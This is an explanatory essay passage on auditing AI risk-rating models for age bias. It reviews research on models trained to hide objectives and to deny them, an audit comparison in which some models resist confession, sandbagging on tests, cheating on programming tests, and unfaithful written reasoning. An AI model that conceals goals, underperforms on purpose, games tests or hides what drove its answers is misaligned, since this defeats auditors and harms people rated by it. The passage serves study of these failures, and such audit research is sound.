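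*UNMASK* (2026) searched a benchmark of human preferences for patterns not specified in advance. Among safety questions, the odds ratio linking apologetic refusals to the raters' choices was 161. In maths, a teacherly opening sentence counted for more than correctness. The search covered only the data, so it shows what a reward model could learn from them, not what any particular model has learned.

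In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a deliberately hidden factor. They trained a language model on 52 false claims about how reward models score answers, so that it would write answers to score well. As *Diff Mining* (2026) describes, one claim was that recipes score higher with chocolate in them, even when it is inappropriate. Another was that reward models penalize a certain feature of Kotlin, a programming language. The researchers then trained the model to conceal all this.

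Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, which the fourth team didn't have. Because only one team lacked the data, it's hard to say how much of its failure was due to access and how much to the team itself. Still, most outsiders who audit a commercial scoring system also lack this access, unless a court orders the vendor to open its files, as one did in *Flores*.

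A later version of the same model has become a standard test for auditing methods. *Split Personality Training* (2026) states that standard techniques detect its hidden behaviour 0 per cent of the time. That presumably refers to methods that only question the model, since people with the training data had succeeded on the original. *Diff Mining* compared the probabilities that the model gave to words before and after the extra training, without questioning the model or using the training data. The words that stood out included "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "AI", the last of which hinted at the common theme of the 52 claims. The method requires a copy of the model from before the extra training, which a vendor would have but an outside auditor usually would not. The claims it brings up can also depend on the text the auditor runs through the model.

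### Looking inside the model

A neural network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between receiving a text and producing an output. Researchers hope to find factors in these activations that nobody would think to ask about.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of such methods described here, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of training the behaviour in, and two ways of training the model not to admit it. An automated investigator, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses at the behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

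| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second model writes many prompts that make the target produce the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes many forced beginnings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Adjusting the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

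The first four rows need no access to the target's activations. Tools that do use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it for models trained more strongly not to confess. Adjusting activations towards honesty made audits worse because the models often reported faults they didn't have, which the investigator then wasted time pursuing.

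Internal methods did have some clear successes. One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. In one version of that model, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, and in 14 with an "activation oracle", a second model that describes activations in words. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the tools that only prompt the model.

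Another planted behaviour is closer to the treatment of young offenders, because it depended on a fact about a person. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company, and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal methods helped to find this. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation helped in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. Similarly, a parole-rating model that treats people differently if they offended before 18 would behave normally until a file contained that fact.

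The investigator often had the right evidence but failed to use it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of test problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to make better use of their tools. They also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise naturally.

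Results from other studies are also mixed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had a team look for models that deliberately did badly on tests. Sparse autoencoders and other internal methods showed promise only after the game, when the researchers already knew which models these were. The study used ten models and one team, too few to estimate how often a method would succeed.

Internal methods do better once the auditor knows what to look for. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's activations that separates padded answers from short ones, by subtracting the average activations of one group from those of the other. Call this direction p, with length 1, and call an answer's activations h. They then removed that component before calculating the score:

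new h = h − (p · h)p

Afterwards, all answers have the same value along p, much as setting age at first arrest to 25 for everyone in S removes the differences between early and late starters. In the older model, the rank correlation between answer length and score on a general benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The reward models' average accuracy on that benchmark fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

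The same repair failed for reward models' tendency to agree with the user. When Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that the models could answer correctly, the models favoured the wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The researchers could not reduce this without also making the models less likely to agree with users who were right. An auditor could look for a direction for youth by comparing files about people who offended at 17 and at 35. If that direction also carried useful information, such as the length of a person's record, removing it would have similar side effects.

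### Can written reasons be trusted?

Language models can explain a rating in words, and many now write out their reasoning before they answer. A parole board might find such an explanation more useful than a point total, but it helps an auditor only if it includes what changed the rating.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether models describe what influences their answers by adding a cue to multiple-choice questions. When the cue influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described that influence 59 per cent of the time. A DeepSeek model without that training did so 7 per cent of the time. If DeepSeek-R1's rate applied to youth in parole files, the written reasons would still leave it out in about four of every ten cases where it mattered.

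Chua and Evans also found some evidence that training with reward models makes explanations less faithful. This may be because an answer scores better if it sounds well argued, and admitting that a cue influenced the answer doesn't sound like a good argument.

How often a model discloses a cue may depend on the cue. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles with hints. It acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. An auditor therefore can't assume that a disclosure rate measured on one kind of cue applies to age. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful explanations on standard questions without planted hints. Models that reason at length gave fewer unfaithful explanations, but still gave some.

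DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, and newer models may disclose more or less. An agency can check its own model by changing the person's age at the time of the crime, keeping the files where the rating changes, and counting how many of the explanations mention age. It can't run the same check on a parole board's past decisions, because it can't ask a panel to decide a case again without knowing about the first hearing.

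### Language models that rate offenders

Researchers have begun to use language models to make predictions like those of COMPAS. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) has several language models argue a case in a simulated juvenile courtroom and then predict, from the usual tabular data, whether a young adult will be re-arrested within three years. Since everyone in the data is a young adult, the test can't show how the models would treat a 50-year-old with the same record.

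*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) includes sample reasoning about whether defendants are at high or low risk, together with scores from a reward model trained to detect unfair reasoning. One step treats a defendant's youth and lack of a juvenile record as signs of low risk. A later step concludes that the defendant is at higher risk because of "the young age and African-American demographics". The samples therefore contain both opposing readings of youth found in American law, without indicating which one the decision requires.

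The fairness scores also differ by how a step treats age. A statement that age, race and sex are neutral factors got 0.97, while the step that counted youth in the defendant's favour got 0.41. These are only two examples, and the second step may have lost points for its poor logic. But if neutrality about age generally scores higher, the scores enforce an exclusion rule. A parole board that must give great weight to youth in a prisoner's favour would then be using a reward model that discourages the reasoning the board is required to use.

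Youth can also affect a model's answer when no age is given. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested models on questions about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries, and found that signs of age, race and gender in a user's writing consistently influenced the answers. For example, models were more likely to shift factual answers towards a conservative view for older people and a liberal one for younger people. Parole applicants write personal statements, and many who have been in prison since 16 had little schooling before that. A model could detect this in their prose.

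A language model may do harm even if it never produces the rating. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that models used to fill in risk assessment forms could bias the scores, and gives as an example DARA, a form that British police use for domestic abuse. This is a warning, not a finding, but an audit that looks only at the formula would miss such bias. Suppose a model fills in the form for S and must classify a police caution for breaking curfew at 15 as an arrest or not. If it counts the caution as an arrest, and the person's first undisputed arrest was at 19, the score rises by 2 points although every weight stays the same.

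### Which tests carry over

The table sorts the tests for tabular scores by how well they work on a model that reads text.

| Test | With text | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and equal errors | Carries over | The auditor needs only ratings and outcomes |
| Counterfactual edit | Carries over, with more work | She can rerun the model, but has to change every sign of age consistently |
| Direction rule for two ages | Carries over for the files tested | The result may differ in files with other wording |
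| Monotonicity and exclusion | Weaken | One violation disproves compliance, but no number of passes proves it |
| Attribution by word | Weakens | Removing "17" leaves an odd sentence, and the impossibility theorems apply to large networks |
| Forbidden pathway | Weakens | Youth can show in any part of the text |
| Agreement of reasons | Weakens | The written reasons often leave out what mattered |
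| Reading the weights | Fails | No single weight belongs to age |
| Dropping the item and refitting | Fails | There is no item to drop |

A language model can give different ratings to the same file, so an auditor using counterfactual edits should have it rate each version several times. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 100 and repeated ratings of one file have a standard deviation of 6. With ten ratings of each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the auditor could detect a 6-point youth penalty in a single file but not a 2-point one. Averaging over 200 files would reveal a typical penalty of 2 points, as long as the penalty doesn't vary too widely between files. She would still need to check individual files for large effects in opposite directions, which can cancel out in the average.

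She should also vary how the file expresses age. It could give a date of birth, state that the applicant was 17, or mention only that he was in his last year of school. If the rating changes with a stated age but not with a date of birth, whether a rule about youth applies to an applicant will depend on how a clerk wrote the file.

Deleting an item, as the Justice Department did with PATTERN, is the repair that transfers worst to language models. If an agency removed every stated age from its parole files, a model might still infer from an applicant's writing and life story that he went to prison as a boy, and the auditor would no longer have a stated age to edit.
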